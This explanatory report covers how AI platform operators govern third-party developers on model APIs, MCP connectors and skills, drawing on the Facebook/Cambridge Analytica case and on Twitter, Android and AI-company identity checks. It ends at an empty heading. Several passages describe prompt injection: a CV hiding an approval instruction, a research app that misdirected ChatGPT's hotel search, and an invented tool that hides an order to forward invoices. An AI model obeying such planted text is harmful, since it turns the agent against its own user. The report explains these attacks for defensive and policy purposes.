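# Governing third-party developers on AI model APIs and agent tool platforms

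## What is a downstream developer, and what can go wrong?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large language models and run them on their own computers. They sell access directly through chat products like ChatGPT and Claude, and they also let outsiders build on the same models. An outside person or firm that does this is a downstream developer. The company that runs the model and sets the terms of access is the platform operator. Both terms also apply to older arrangements. Facebook was the platform operator for the quizzes and games that ran on its users' accounts, and a phone network is the platform operator for firms that send automated calls and texts over it.

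Third-party developers can build on a model in two ways. In the first, the developer has the users, and its software sends requests through a model API, a paid interface to a model on its maker's servers. Snap did this in 2023, when it put a chatbot named My AI into Snapchat and ran it on OpenAI's technology. In the second, the platform operator has the users, and its model calls the developer's software. The model is then an agent, which means it can act through tools, for instance by reading mail or running code, as well as answer in text. A tool is one function that the agent can call, described to it by a name, a description and a list of accepted inputs. Agents usually find and call tools on outside servers through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A connector is a listed integration that gives an agent the tools of an outside service, such as Slack or Google Drive.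 OpenAI also calls connectors "apps".

Other writers use these terms differently. In early 2024, the Center for American Progress's *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* used "developer" only for the company that makes the model. It called a firm like Snap a "deployer", a term from a draft of the European Union's AI Act.

OpenAI (2025) counted 4 million developers who had built with its technology by October 2025, and has since reported that its APIs process more than 15 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports 888 apps in ChatGPT's directory in May 2026, and Claude's directory held over 950 connectors in July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Outside these curated lists, the open MCP registry held 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026, according to *What a Random Draw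 from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026).

### A request through a product built on a model API

Suppose a small software firm, the developer, has built a chat assistant for a travel agency, and a customer asks it about a refund. Her question goes first to the developer's server, where the developer can read, store or refuse it. The developer's software then adds standing instructions on what the assistant is for and how it should behave, the earlier messages, and perhaps her booking record. She doesn't see any of this being added. The software sends all of it, along with her question, to the platform operator with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill.

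The platform operator can see the full text of the request and knows whose key came with it. It usually does not know who the customer is, and it sees the product only through the requests. It can block the request by rejecting the key or by running a filter over the text. The model may also refuse the request, since its maker trained it to refuse some. The reply goes back to the developer, who can log, edit or drop it before the customer reads anything.

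Webber's *Who holds the keys?* describes the same route for corporate software and notes that some business customers use their own API key in the developer's product. The platform operator then knows the customer's account but may have no record of the firm that wrote the software.

A platform operator sits upstream of the product, so even one that reads every request has a limited view. The Center for American Progress pointed out that training and filters deal with what a model writes, while much misuse lies in what the product does. For example, a developer who hides from users that they are talking to a machine may be breaking the operator's rules without any single reply looking wrong. The Center also found that operators ran fixed abuse filters in their own chat products but asked very little of API customers. That finding is nearly three years old and may not describe today's rules.

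### A request through an agent and a connector

Wang and colleagues use the example of a ChatGPT user who has connected a flight-booking app and a calendar app. She asks ChatGPT for a flight to Tokyo next Friday, then asks it to put the departure in her calendar. In MCP terms, ChatGPT is the host, the program where the conversation takes place, and each app is a server that its developer runs.

1. **Connection.** The user chooses the app, signs in to her account with the outside service if the app needs one, and approves the access it requests. The host fetches the server's list of tools. She can walk away at this point, and in a company workspace an administrator can block the app.
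2. **Choice of tool.** She types her request. The host has the whole conversation; the developer has seen nothing of it yet. The model picks a tool and fills in its inputs. She need not have named the app, since ChatGPT can call a connected app whenever the model finds it relevant.
3. **Approval.** The host may show her the call and wait for a yes. Under the Model Context Protocol specification there "should" always be a human able to deny a call. In technical standards "should" marks a recommendation and "must" a duty, so a host that skips the question still complies.
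4. **The call.** The inputs reach the developer's server, and the developer can now read and keep them. The server can refuse the call. So can the service behind it, if the user never granted the access that the call needs.
5. **The result.** The server's answer goes back into the conversation, where the host can see it and the model reads it along with everything else. When the user turns to her calendar, the model carries the flight details from one developer's tool to the other's.

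It is less clear than it seems how much the developer learns about the user. Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, a server should receive only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. But the developer writes the list of inputs and the model fills it in, so together they determine what counts as needed. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns users that an app may receive relevant parts of the conversation, stored memories about the user, and the user's IP address and approximate location, and that the app's provider then handles this data under its own terms. The platform operator cannot see what happens to the data after that.

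Where the server runs also matters. Some MCP servers are packages that users install on their own machines, while others run on the developer's computers, where the developer can change them without users installing anything. In the August count, 49.7% of registered servers were remote only and 43.6% were local packages; six weeks earlier, local packages were ahead. The local packages mostly serve programmers. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,436 MCP tools, tools for IT work made up 90% of package downloads, though download counts don't include connectors that people switch on inside a chat product.

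Agents can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts for a kind of task, such as filling in a company's expense form. According to Anthropic, Claude first sees only each skill's name and one-line description, then reads the full instructions when a request matches, and opens further files if the instructions refer to them. A skill needs no outside server, so there may be no call to a third party for anyone to inspect. Anthropic does not review skills that users upload or share with one another, and it advises people to read the files before turning a skill on. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) announced an open standard for skills, so the same skill can now work in other companies' agents too.

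### Access tokens and scopes

When the calendar app adds an event, the calendar service needs proof that the account's owner agreed. On the early web, the user gave the app her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the internet standard that replaced this practice, lists the problems with sharing passwords. The app had to store the password and could use it to do far more than its job required. The user could shut out one app only by changing the password, which shut out all the others as well.

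Under the standard, the app sends the user to the calendar service's own sign-in page, where she logs in and approves the request. The service then issues the app an access token, a credential that lets an app act on an account without the user's password. The app presents the token with each request, and the service checks it. Every token has a scope, the named set of data and actions it permits. The service can cancel one app's token without affecting the others.

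Google's calendar scopes vary widely in how much access they give. The broadest one Google lists allows an app to see, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access. Narrower ones cover viewing and editing events, or only viewing them, and a Google page in Chinese also lists one that shows only when the user is free. An app that looks for a free hour for a meeting needs only that last scope. If the app also asks for the user's mail, the user can grant access to the calendar and refuse access to the mail, as in an example from Google's *How to handle granular permissions*. Scopes can also limit agents. An MCP server may show an agent only the tools that the user's token covers, so an agent with view-only access never sees the delete tool.

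A scope limits what an app can access, but not what the developer does with the data afterwards. An app with permission to view calendar events can use the same token to read a hospital appointment whether the developer wants to avoid a scheduling clash or sell the information to an advertiser. Facebook faced this problem when data that one app had gathered reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

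### Two differences from older platforms

Platform operators now give developers access to a capability as well as data. A calendar app is dangerous because it can open its users' calendars, but a developer with a model API key can do harm without touching any user's account, because the key lets them write, converse and program at scale. Scopes do little to prevent this, because a request to draft a bank's genuine security notice looks much like a request to draft a forged one, and the same key allows both. Providing a capability is not entirely new, since phone networks have always let their customers call strangers.

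The other difference is that a model decides which tool to call by reading natural language. On a phone, the user taps an app, and the operating system keeps each app's memory and files separate. Wang and colleagues argue that ChatGPT has no equivalent separation because the user's messages and every app's text share one conversation, and the model uses all of it to choose the next tool call.

That makes prompt injection possible, where text in material an agent reads gets it to follow someone other than its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model may obey. David C explains that a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in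 division between instructions and data. Databases had a similar problem, which programmers fixed by making the database treat certain input strictly as data. He doubts that such a fix exists for language models. Model makers do train their models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above text from tools. This training makes the attack harder but doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the ranking.

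Wang and colleagues tested the attack on ChatGPT with their own app. The app inserted text into the shared conversation, and when the user later turned to a legitimate hotel app, the model searched in the wrong city. The method worked on six current models. They showed that one app can corrupt another's work on a live commercial platform, but their experiment could not measure how often this happens. Fixing the problem is awkward because the shared conversation also lets the model copy a flight time into a calendar.

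### Four kinds of misuse

The examples in this list are invented.

1. **Data misuse.** A developer misuses data or account access that users gave it. *A scheduling app reads its users' calendars to find free hours and sells a list of those who visit fertility clinics.*
2. **Model misuse.** A developer uses the model itself to do harm, or runs a harmful product on it. *A firm rents a model through the API and has it write thousands of personal letters asking pensioners for their bank details.*
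3. **Tool attack.** A tool supplier attacks the agent's user. *A free currency converter returns, along with the exchange rate, a hidden instruction to forward the user's latest invoices.*
4. **Hijacked access.** An outsider steals or buys an honest developer's access. *A criminal finds the travel agency's API key in a public code repository and runs his own business on it.*

Data misuse and tool attacks can look alike, since both can let a stranger read someone's mail. In data misuse, the user knowingly grants access and the developer uses it for a purpose she didn't agree to. In a tool attack, the tool's supplier turns the agent against its user to reach things she never gave the supplier access to. The CV trick fits none of the four categories because the applicant isn't a developer, but a hostile tool supplier exploits the same weakness from a better position.

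Attackers already publish malicious tools. *SkillLite* (2026) cites a survey of 98,380 skills from public registries in which researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630. It also cites a Cisco report of more than 800 malicious skills in one registry, ClawHub, roughly a fifth of its total. The rates probably differ partly because the survey counted only skills whose behaviour researchers had confirmed. An attacker who floods one registry can also push its share of malicious skills very high.

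### Where the platform operator can act

A platform operator has six points at which it can intervene, from a developer's arrival to its removal.

| Control point | On a model API | For tools, connectors and skills |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Decide who gets an account and a key | Decide who may submit a connector |
| Review | Examine a product before granting wider access | Examine a connector before listing it |
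| Permissions | Limit which models a key opens, and how many requests it may send | Limit the scopes a connector may ask for and the tools an agent may use |
| User approval | Little scope: the user is on the developer's screen | Ask the user before the agent reads or acts |
| Monitoring and audit | Examine requests and replies under each key | Examine tool calls and results; inspect the supplier |
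| Revocation | Cancel the key or close the account | Remove the listing, cut the connection, cancel tokens |

Permissions and user approval are easy to confuse, partly because of on-screen labels. The "app permissions" in OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* are approval settings, which range from "always ask" to, for some apps, "allow all actions". Changing these settings affects when the user must approve an action, but not the app's access. To remove access, the user has to disconnect the app or have an administrator disable it. OpenAI does not allow standing approval for financial trades, so the user must confirm each one in a step that the financial provider controls.

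Revoking an app's access stops it from receiving new data but does not delete what has already been shared. OpenAI notes that when a user disconnects an app, the chats, files and memories ChatGPT has already saved remain until the user deletes them separately. Data the developer has already received is on the developer's own servers, and cancelling the app's token does not delete it.

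## How did app developers misuse Facebook's data, and what followed?

The Facebook Platform was a set of tools and APIs that outside developers used to build games, quizzes and other apps on top of Facebook accounts. One developer, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan, ran a personality quiz that gathered data from as many as 87 million profiles. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used it to profile and target voters and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. This became a public scandal in March 2018. Cambridge Analytica closed that year, but the lawsuits against Facebook, now Meta, continue.

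The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) describes Facebook's part in detail. Facebook had already agreed to settle when the government filed it, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The judge who approved the settlement (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020) called the alleged conduct "stunning" but noted that the government had not proved it at trial. Some of the allegations quote internal Facebook documents and are hard to dispute, while the rest are the government's version of events.

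### One user's consent, her friends' data

In April 2010 Facebook launched the first version of its Graph API, the interface apps used to request data from Facebook. A user who installed an app saw a screen listing the data it requested and decided whether to agree. Her agreement could also cover data about her friends, which Facebook then sent to the developer without asking the friends.

The Department of Justice listed 30 kinds of friends' data that a developer could collect this way, including birthdays, photos, check-ins, relationship details, work history and political views. Facebook shared nearly all of them by default, with religious and political views among the few exceptions. Very few people opted out, which required finding an option called "Apps others use" on a separate settings page for apps. Someone who used no apps had little reason to open that page. Limiting posts to "Friends"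 on the main privacy page did not keep them from friends' apps.

Facebook's Platform had strict policies, but developers registered an app by ticking a box to agree to them. Under the policies, an app could request only data that it needed to run or that improved it for the user, and its developer could not pass any data to an advertising network or data broker. An automated tool confirmed that the app linked to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not read what it linked to, and it routinely granted broad permissions without checking whether the app needed them. By 2012 the Platform had more than 36 million apps.

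Kogan's quiz shows how one person's consent could expose many other people's data. Facebook said in 2018 that about 270,000 people had installed it. The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026) gives an upper estimate of 87 million affected users. On these figures, each installer exposed an average of about 320 other people's profiles, and 99.7% of the people in the data had never installed the quiz. Even the installers had agreed to share their data with a quiz, not with a political consultancy.

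### The order of 2012

In 2012, years before the scandal, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, charged that this arrangement made Facebook's privacy settings deceptive, because a person who restricted her posts to friends would not expect outside developers' apps to read them. Facebook settled by accepting an order that became final that August.

The order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how much control users had over their data or how much of it third parties could access. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme that addressed foreseeable risks, and to hire an independent professional to assess the programme every two years. But under the order, Facebook could keep sharing friends' data if it described the practice honestly and kept the risks under reasonable control.

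Around the time of the settlement, Facebook added a warning to its privacy page that the people a user shares with can pass her information on to apps. About four months after the order took effect, Facebook removed the warning from the desktop page, though it was still sharing the data. The Department of Justice later treated this as the same deception that the FTC had charged in 2012.

### The promise of April 2014 and its exceptions

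Facebook's own staff had doubts about sharing data on users' friends with apps. In September 2013 the company audited a set of apps to decide whether to withdraw their permissions, and found that the apps had made hundreds of millions of requests in 30 days. One app had made more than 450 million, about 33 for each of its monthly users, or roughly one per user per day. A legitimate app might need that many, so the count alone is weak evidence of misuse. An employee's reaction is more informative: "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". A month later, senior managers observed that developers were widely misusing the permissions for friends' data.

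By then Facebook had decided to stop giving apps data about users' friends. According to an internal document from August 2013, users "should not be able to act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. Facebook announced the change at its developer conference on 30 April 2014, telling the audience that a new version of the Graph API would not offer friends' data and that from then on "everyone has to choose to share their own data with an app themselves".

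Apps already on the Platform, however, kept the old access for another year. Facebook told developers about this but not users. Developers needed the transition period to rewrite their software, but it also gave anyone who wanted a copy of the friends' data twelve months' notice to collect it.

Facebook closed the old version to most developers on 30 April 2015, but it privately let some keep using it, for months in some cases and years in others. The Department of Justice referred to "dozens" of these "Whitelisted Developers" in one passage and "more than two dozen" in another. They included gaming, retail and technology companies and makers of dating apps. A few had received access for a beta test, and Facebook left it switched on until June 2018. Those last cases look more like neglect than favour, but either way, users' friends could not have known from Facebook's settings or announcements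 that their data was still being shared.

### Milder enforcement for developers who brought in revenue

Facebook gave nearly every developer access, so it depended on punishing those who broke the rules. The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook considered how much a developer was worth to it when deciding how severely and quickly to punish them, and that it hid this from the independent assessor. The settlement left these allegations unproved.

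The most specific evidence concerns developers' access to data, not their punishment. In 2013 Facebook considered sorting developers by whether they spent at least $250,000 on its mobile advertising. According to internal documents, Facebook would ask the bigger spenders to confirm that they needed the data, while the smaller ones would lose access. When it prepared to remove friends' data from the API, Facebook also evaluated whether the affected apps bought advertising, generated revenue or offered data in return.

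Facebook drew this line by advertising spend. Avoiding disruption to many users could be a good reason to treat large apps more gently, but an app can have many users and buy no advertising. The wider claim about punishment rests on the Department's summary, which gives no example of a rule-breaker that escaped punishment because it was a valuable customer.

### The App Developer Investigation

In March 2018 Facebook promised to review every app that had access to large amounts of data before the 2014 change. Archibong, the company's vice president of product partnerships, reported the results so far in *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation*. Hundreds of people worked on the review, including lawyers, outside investigators, data scientists and engineers. They first chose apps by how many users they had and how much data they could access, and later also by signs that an app might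 break the rules. If an app raised concerns, they investigated the developer's background and analysed what the app had done on the Platform. Facebook could then question the developer, carry out an inspection or ban the app.

By 2019 the investigation had covered millions of apps, and Facebook had suspended tens of thousands of them. Court documents unsealed in Massachusetts that year put the number at 69,000. Both figures overstate the problem the review had found, because the suspended apps came from only about 400 developers. If the 69,000 apps belonged to the same group, each developer had about 170 on average. Many of the suspended apps were test versions that never went live, and Facebook suspended many others because their developers did not answer its questions. It banned only a few apps outright.

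One of these was myPersonality, which had shared users' information with researchers and companies under weak protections. The developer refused when Facebook asked to audit the app. Facebook could then ban the app, but it could not learn what had happened to the data by doing so. Facebook also sued Rankwave, a South Korean data analytics company, for failing to cooperate.

A suspension was therefore not evidence of misuse, and an app that passed the investigation could still have misused data. The investigators could study an app's activity on Facebook's servers, but they needed the developer's cooperation to learn what it had done elsewhere. Jerome and Johnson argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Common Sense Media* (2020), a court brief for a children's advocacy group, that the public still did not know how effective the investigation had been.

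When New Mexico's case against Meta went to trial in September 2026, a former employee testified that pressure to finish and executives' anger over the cost had weakened the post-Cambridge Analytica investigation (Law360, *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*). An expert witness told the jury that Facebook had closed investigations of dubious developers without acting (Law360, *Facebook Third-Party Apps Took User Data, Jury Told*).

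The jurors also watched a recorded deposition of Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's former chief operating officer. She answered "I don't know" to questions about six gaps in app vetting that a review by the law firm Gibson Dunn later listed, according to *Sandberg said 'I don't know' to 6 Facebook app-vetting gaps, video shows* (Rijo, 2026). A Meta vice president attributed Gibson Dunn's and Sandberg's criticism of the company's data handling to a lack of understanding, according to Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told*.

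The jury found 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives wilfully deceptive, including nine about its response to Cambridge Analytica (Hendrix, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, 2026). In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, and Meta says it will appeal. The verdict concerns what Facebook told the public, so it does not establish how many developers misused data. Meta's lawyers argued that in five years New Mexico had found only one other data breach (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). That defence is weaker if, as the Department of Justice had alleged, the full scale of the misuse was unknown partly because Facebook had not kept good records.

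### The order of 2019 and the attempt to change it

To settle the federal case, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, nearly a quarter of its after-tax profit for 2018, and to accept a new 20-year order. The FTC's members approved the deal by three votes to two, as the FTC (2019) announced. The text of the order accompanies the Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order* (2019). It imposes four duties on Facebook in dealing with developers of outside apps and websites:

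- **Annual certification.** Every year, Facebook must have each developer certify that it follows the Platform's terms and state its purpose for each type of data it receives.
- **Termination.** Facebook must cut off any type of data for which the developer has not certified a purpose. A developer that does not certify at all loses everything, unless it puts this right within 30 days.
- **Monitoring.** Facebook must carry out manual reviews and automated scans, and assess, audit or test compliance at least once a year.
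- **Enforcement by severity.** Facebook may weigh only the seriousness and impact of a violation, the developer's malice or past record, and the law.

The fourth duty rules out the favouritism that the government had alleged. The first is weaker than it looks, since a developer willing to sell data would probably also sign a false certificate. Still, an auditor can compare a written purpose for each type of data with the app's behaviour, which was not possible with a ticked box. Facebook must also report any incident in which a third party obtained the data of 500 or more users in violation of its terms.

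The order requires Facebook to get a user's express consent before sharing her restricted information in a way that materially exceeds her privacy settings. Facebook does not need her consent if another user who is allowed to see the information starts the sharing and it stays within those settings, so the order does not fully adopt the principle that people share only their own data.

In 2023 the FTC concluded that the order was not working well enough, and it ordered Meta to show cause why the terms should not change. It alleged that Meta had failed to run the effective privacy programme that both orders required, according to a summary by the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2024). The proposed changes went well beyond app developers. They would ban Meta from profiting from minors' data and tighten the limits on facial recognition, KSL reported in *Meta cannot delay FTC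 from reopening privacy probe, court says*.

Meta "vigorously" disputed the facts at a hearing before the FTC (2024), but it mainly argued that the agency had no power to rewrite a settlement. The commissioners rejected that argument in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. In March 2024 the appeals court refused to stop the FTC while Meta's lawsuit continued. In May 2025 it revived that lawsuit, which a lower court had dismissed, according to MLex's *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025). Meta then asked again for the FTC to be stopped, and the government opposed the request in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

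In late 2026, more than three years after the FTC's move, Meta and the FTC were still arguing about who may change the order. Meta's lawyer told a federal judge at the time that the court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

### What each control would have stopped

Narrower permissions would have made the largest difference. If the Graph API had never offered friends' data, Kogan's quiz could have collected at most 270,000 profiles. He could still have passed those on, but the limit would have protected everyone who had not installed the quiz, without anyone having to judge whether Kogan was trustworthy.

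Review before access might also have worked. A reviewer could have asked why a personality quiz needed the work history of a user's friends, and Facebook's policy would have supported a refusal. The workload would have been manageable if reviewers had focused on sensitive requests. Facebook's managers saw reports in 2014 that more than 13,000 apps requested friends' data every day. At an hour per app, seven people could have reviewed that many in about a year. However, a developer who gave a plausible research purpose might still have passed, and reviewers could not have detected a later sale of the data.

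An identity check would probably have changed little, because Kogan was a real researcher and his name would have given Facebook no reason for alarm. Knowing who a developer is helps more after harm has occurred. The FTC could bring cases against Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its chief executive, Alexander Nix, because it knew who they were.

The people who installed the quiz had approved its access to data. That approval failed as a safeguard because, for each installation, Facebook asked only one of the roughly 320 people whose data was at stake. Asking each friend would have stopped most of the collection, since few people would have agreed to share data with a quiz they had never seen. The same gap exists today when a user connects her mailbox to an AI agent, because the people who wrote to her have not approved the connection.

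Monitoring could have revealed how much data the quiz was taking, since Facebook was able to count requests, as its 2013 audit showed. But the API allowed those requests, so monitoring only for broken rules would not have flagged them. The transfer to Cambridge Analytica was a clear violation, but it happened where Facebook could not see it.

Revoking the quiz app's access would have helped only if Facebook had done it before the quiz finished collecting data. Cancelling an access token does not delete data already downloaded by the developer, who can copy and share it without contacting Facebook's servers. According to the Department of Justice, by 2018 Facebook could not determine where most of the data taken from the Platform had gone or how developers had used it. Facebook could ask developers about the data, audit those who agreed and sue those who refused.

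The 2019 order did little about data that developers had already copied. When a user deletes information, Facebook has 30 days to make sure that outside developers can no longer get it from servers under Facebook's control, but this duty does not cover copies on developers' own servers. Facebook had already removed several APIs after the scandal broke in 2018, and academic researchers lost access to data as a result. Those removals affected only future collection. Much of the older data stays useful for a long time, since a person's birthday and home town do not change.

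## Does checking who a developer is keep abusers out?

A platform operator that checks a new developer can learn that a real person or a registered company is behind the account, that someone can pay the bill, and usually which country the developer is in. It can't learn what the developer intends or will do next year. It also can't learn who will use the account later, since a developer can lend, sell or lose his login.

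Identity checks can still be useful. An operator that knows a developer's name can recognise him when he returns after a ban, and regulators have someone to pursue, as they did with Kogan. Checks also make it harder to open accounts in bulk. A spammer can invent a thousand email addresses in an afternoon but would struggle to find a thousand people willing to hold their passports up to a camera.

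### Twitter's application form

In July 2018, Twitter began requiring anyone who wanted new access to its APIs to apply for a developer account, describe in detail what they would do with it, and pass a policy review (*New developer requirements to protect our platform*, 2018). Developers who already had access could keep it for the time being. VentureBeat (2018) reported that Twitter had been trying the process since November 2017 on developers requesting its premium APIs. The process checked applicants' purpose more than their identity, and applicants could lie about their purpose.

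In the same announcement, Twitter said it had removed more than 143,000 apps between April and June for breaking its policies. It removed a similar number in the first quarter, and those apps had sent more than 130 million spammy tweets, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Twitter tightens third-party app requirements, with over 140,000 booted this quarter* (2018). The removals show how much abuse had built up under the old rules, but they are not evidence that the new rule worked, because Twitter made them before it extended the rule to everyone. Twitter also didn't specify which policies the apps had broken, as VentureBeat noted.

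The one figure on screening itself comes from a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, in which Twitter wrote that it rejected about 5% of each year's applications for its Enterprise APIs because the applicant or the purpose broke its policies or posed a risk. That rate doesn't show how well screening worked, because nothing in the letter indicates how many applicants were dishonest. Large bot networks did survive. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes an arms race between bot operators and Twitter's moderators, and its dataset covers 212,000 bots. The study did not measure the effect of the application rule.

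Twitter paired the form with limits on volume, which probably mattered as much. By default, one developer account could register ten apps, and each app could post 300 tweets and retweets every three hours across all its users. A spammer with one approved account could therefore send at most 24,000 tweets a day and had to pass another review to send more.

### Google's verification of Android developers

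Android users can install apps from outside Google's store (sideloading). In August 2025 Google announced that developers of these apps would have to verify their identity too. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, explained that scammers were hiding behind anonymity to publish fake apps, and that when Google took one down, the same people quickly released another. She compared the new rule to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening, because Google would confirm who the developer was without examining the app.

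Frey's main figure was that Google had found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded internet sources than in apps available through Google Play. Google had verified developers on Play since 2023, but it also screens the apps there, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to verification. Frey wrote that verification had helped to stop bad actors on Play, but she gave no numbers from before and after it was introduced.

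Android developers must supply a legal name, address, email, phone number and possibly a government ID, according to Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*. They must also register each app. The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026, according to Keverenge's *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. Google had first planned to cover every app in those countries, but by June it had narrowed the launch to installs from seven app stores, including its own and Samsung's, according to Forsythe's *Android developer verification* (2026). The first phase therefore left out most of the sideloading that Frey's figure referred to. Google will extend the check worldwide from January 2027 and, over several months, to every source of apps.

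Google made two exceptions. Students and hobbyists can open an account that lets them share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing ID (Pogorelec, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, 2026). A criminal could open one under a false name but would reach few victims with it. Experienced users can also install unregistered apps through a special process that includes a 24-hour wait (Bonggolto, *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*, 2026). Google designed that process to resist scams in which someone pressures the victim into installing an app, and the wait gives the victim time to hang up and ask someone else.

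Independent developers objected strongly. The software company Nextcloud (2026) published an open letter to Google that about 40 organisations signed in February 2026. They argued that Google should not police apps that people get from other sources, and that a central register would let it disable any app on almost any Android phone. They also wrote that nobody had shown Android's existing protections to be insufficient. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, focused on what governments could do with the register. It gave the example of a developer whose app helps dissidents avoid surveillance, and who would have to trust Google not to hand over his name.

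Google's scheme creates a more technical problem for F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source apps. F-Droid builds each app itself from the public source code and signs the result, so a developer can't slip in anything that the public code doesn't contain. Google's scheme assumes that the developer signs the app, and OSnews argued that F-Droid could not continue in its current form under it. According to TechSpot, F-Droid pointed out that Google Play still delivers malware. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks verification is enough, although Google already concedes the point in its airport comparison.

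According to Google, registered apps now make up over 99% of Android installs, and registering one takes less than ten minutes. Inconvenience is therefore a weak objection for most developers, but EFF's concern about the few who have good reason to stay anonymous remains. It is too early to know whether Android users will encounter less malware.

### What model companies ask for

In the early days of its API, OpenAI approved each customer's use individually. In April 2025 it began to ask organisations for ID. It described the check as a way to unlock its most advanced models and reduce unsafe use, Singh wrote in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. Anthropic now asks some users for ID as well. Both companies also run programmes that relax a model's safeguards for people who defend computer systems, because defenders often send the same requests as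 attackers.

The table is based on OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* and *Cyber Verification Program*, and OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, its cybersecurity access programme.

| Check | What the applicant shows | What the applicant gains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Legal name, address, official documents and, on request, a tax or registration number | Eligibility for certain products and models |
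| OpenAI, individual | A physical government ID and, on request, a selfie | Eligibility for certain products and models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | For individuals: an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key | Fewer refusals of security work on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | A separate, higher approval | Fewer refusals on the stronger GPT-6 Astra; specialised security models for approved organisations |
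| Anthropic, individual or organisation | A physical government ID and perhaps a live selfie; organisations add their name, address and registration number | Use of "certain capabilities" |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | An application, from a paid plan or a linked cloud account | One of three levels of access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |

OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 with an automated identity check and later added higher tiers for people who prove that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Organisations fill in a form about who they are and how they plan to use the access. OpenAI makes their answers part of the contract, so an organisation that lies is in breach of it. OpenAI can still block or reroute an approved user's request if it looks like offensive cyber activity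 or is too ambiguous.

The hardware key is a small device that the user needs when signing in, and nobody can copy the secret inside it. The key makes it likelier that the person OpenAI identified by ID is still the one using the account months later. OpenAI gave individuals until 1 October 2026 to get one.

These checks can wrongly approve people and wrongly refuse them. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected individuals, who had to apply again. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer complains that the scanner accepted his ID but OpenAI still refused him, gave no reason and barred another try. One complaint can't show how common this is, but it is consistent with OpenAI's stated policy that staff can't override a result and won't give details of a decision, though some applicants can retry or appeal. Anthropic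 invites people who fail its check to get in touch, and it can look at their records when it considers an appeal.

### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic has gone furthest in tying access to identity. In June 2026, it released one model under two names (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Everyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards, but only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos, which had some of those safeguards lifted.

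Anthropic split version 5.2 into Fable and Mythos again on 9 November, and opened Mythos to more applicants. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos cost the same. When a Fable user's request triggers the cybersecurity safeguards, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, while Opus 5 answers requests that trigger the biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. When Anthropic first released Fable in June, requests triggered its safeguards in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

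This arrangement makes a wrong refusal less harmful, because a small firm that can't get Mythos still has a very capable model for nearly all its work. If it failed an all-or-nothing check, it would have no access at all. But a wrong approval becomes more serious, since a criminal who gets through receives the model with fewer safeguards. Fable and Mythos are also the same underlying model, so someone who gets around Fable's safeguards may get much of what Mythos offers without showing any ID.

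Anthropic is also trying a way to serve defenders it hasn't vetted. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can instruct the model directly. Anthropic is therefore working with security companies to run Mythos inside their products. A customer of such a product might receive a list of suggested repairs but couldn't ask the model for an attack. Anthropic then has to trust the companies that build the products, which are far fewer than their customers.

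### Fake accounts, stolen keys and resold access

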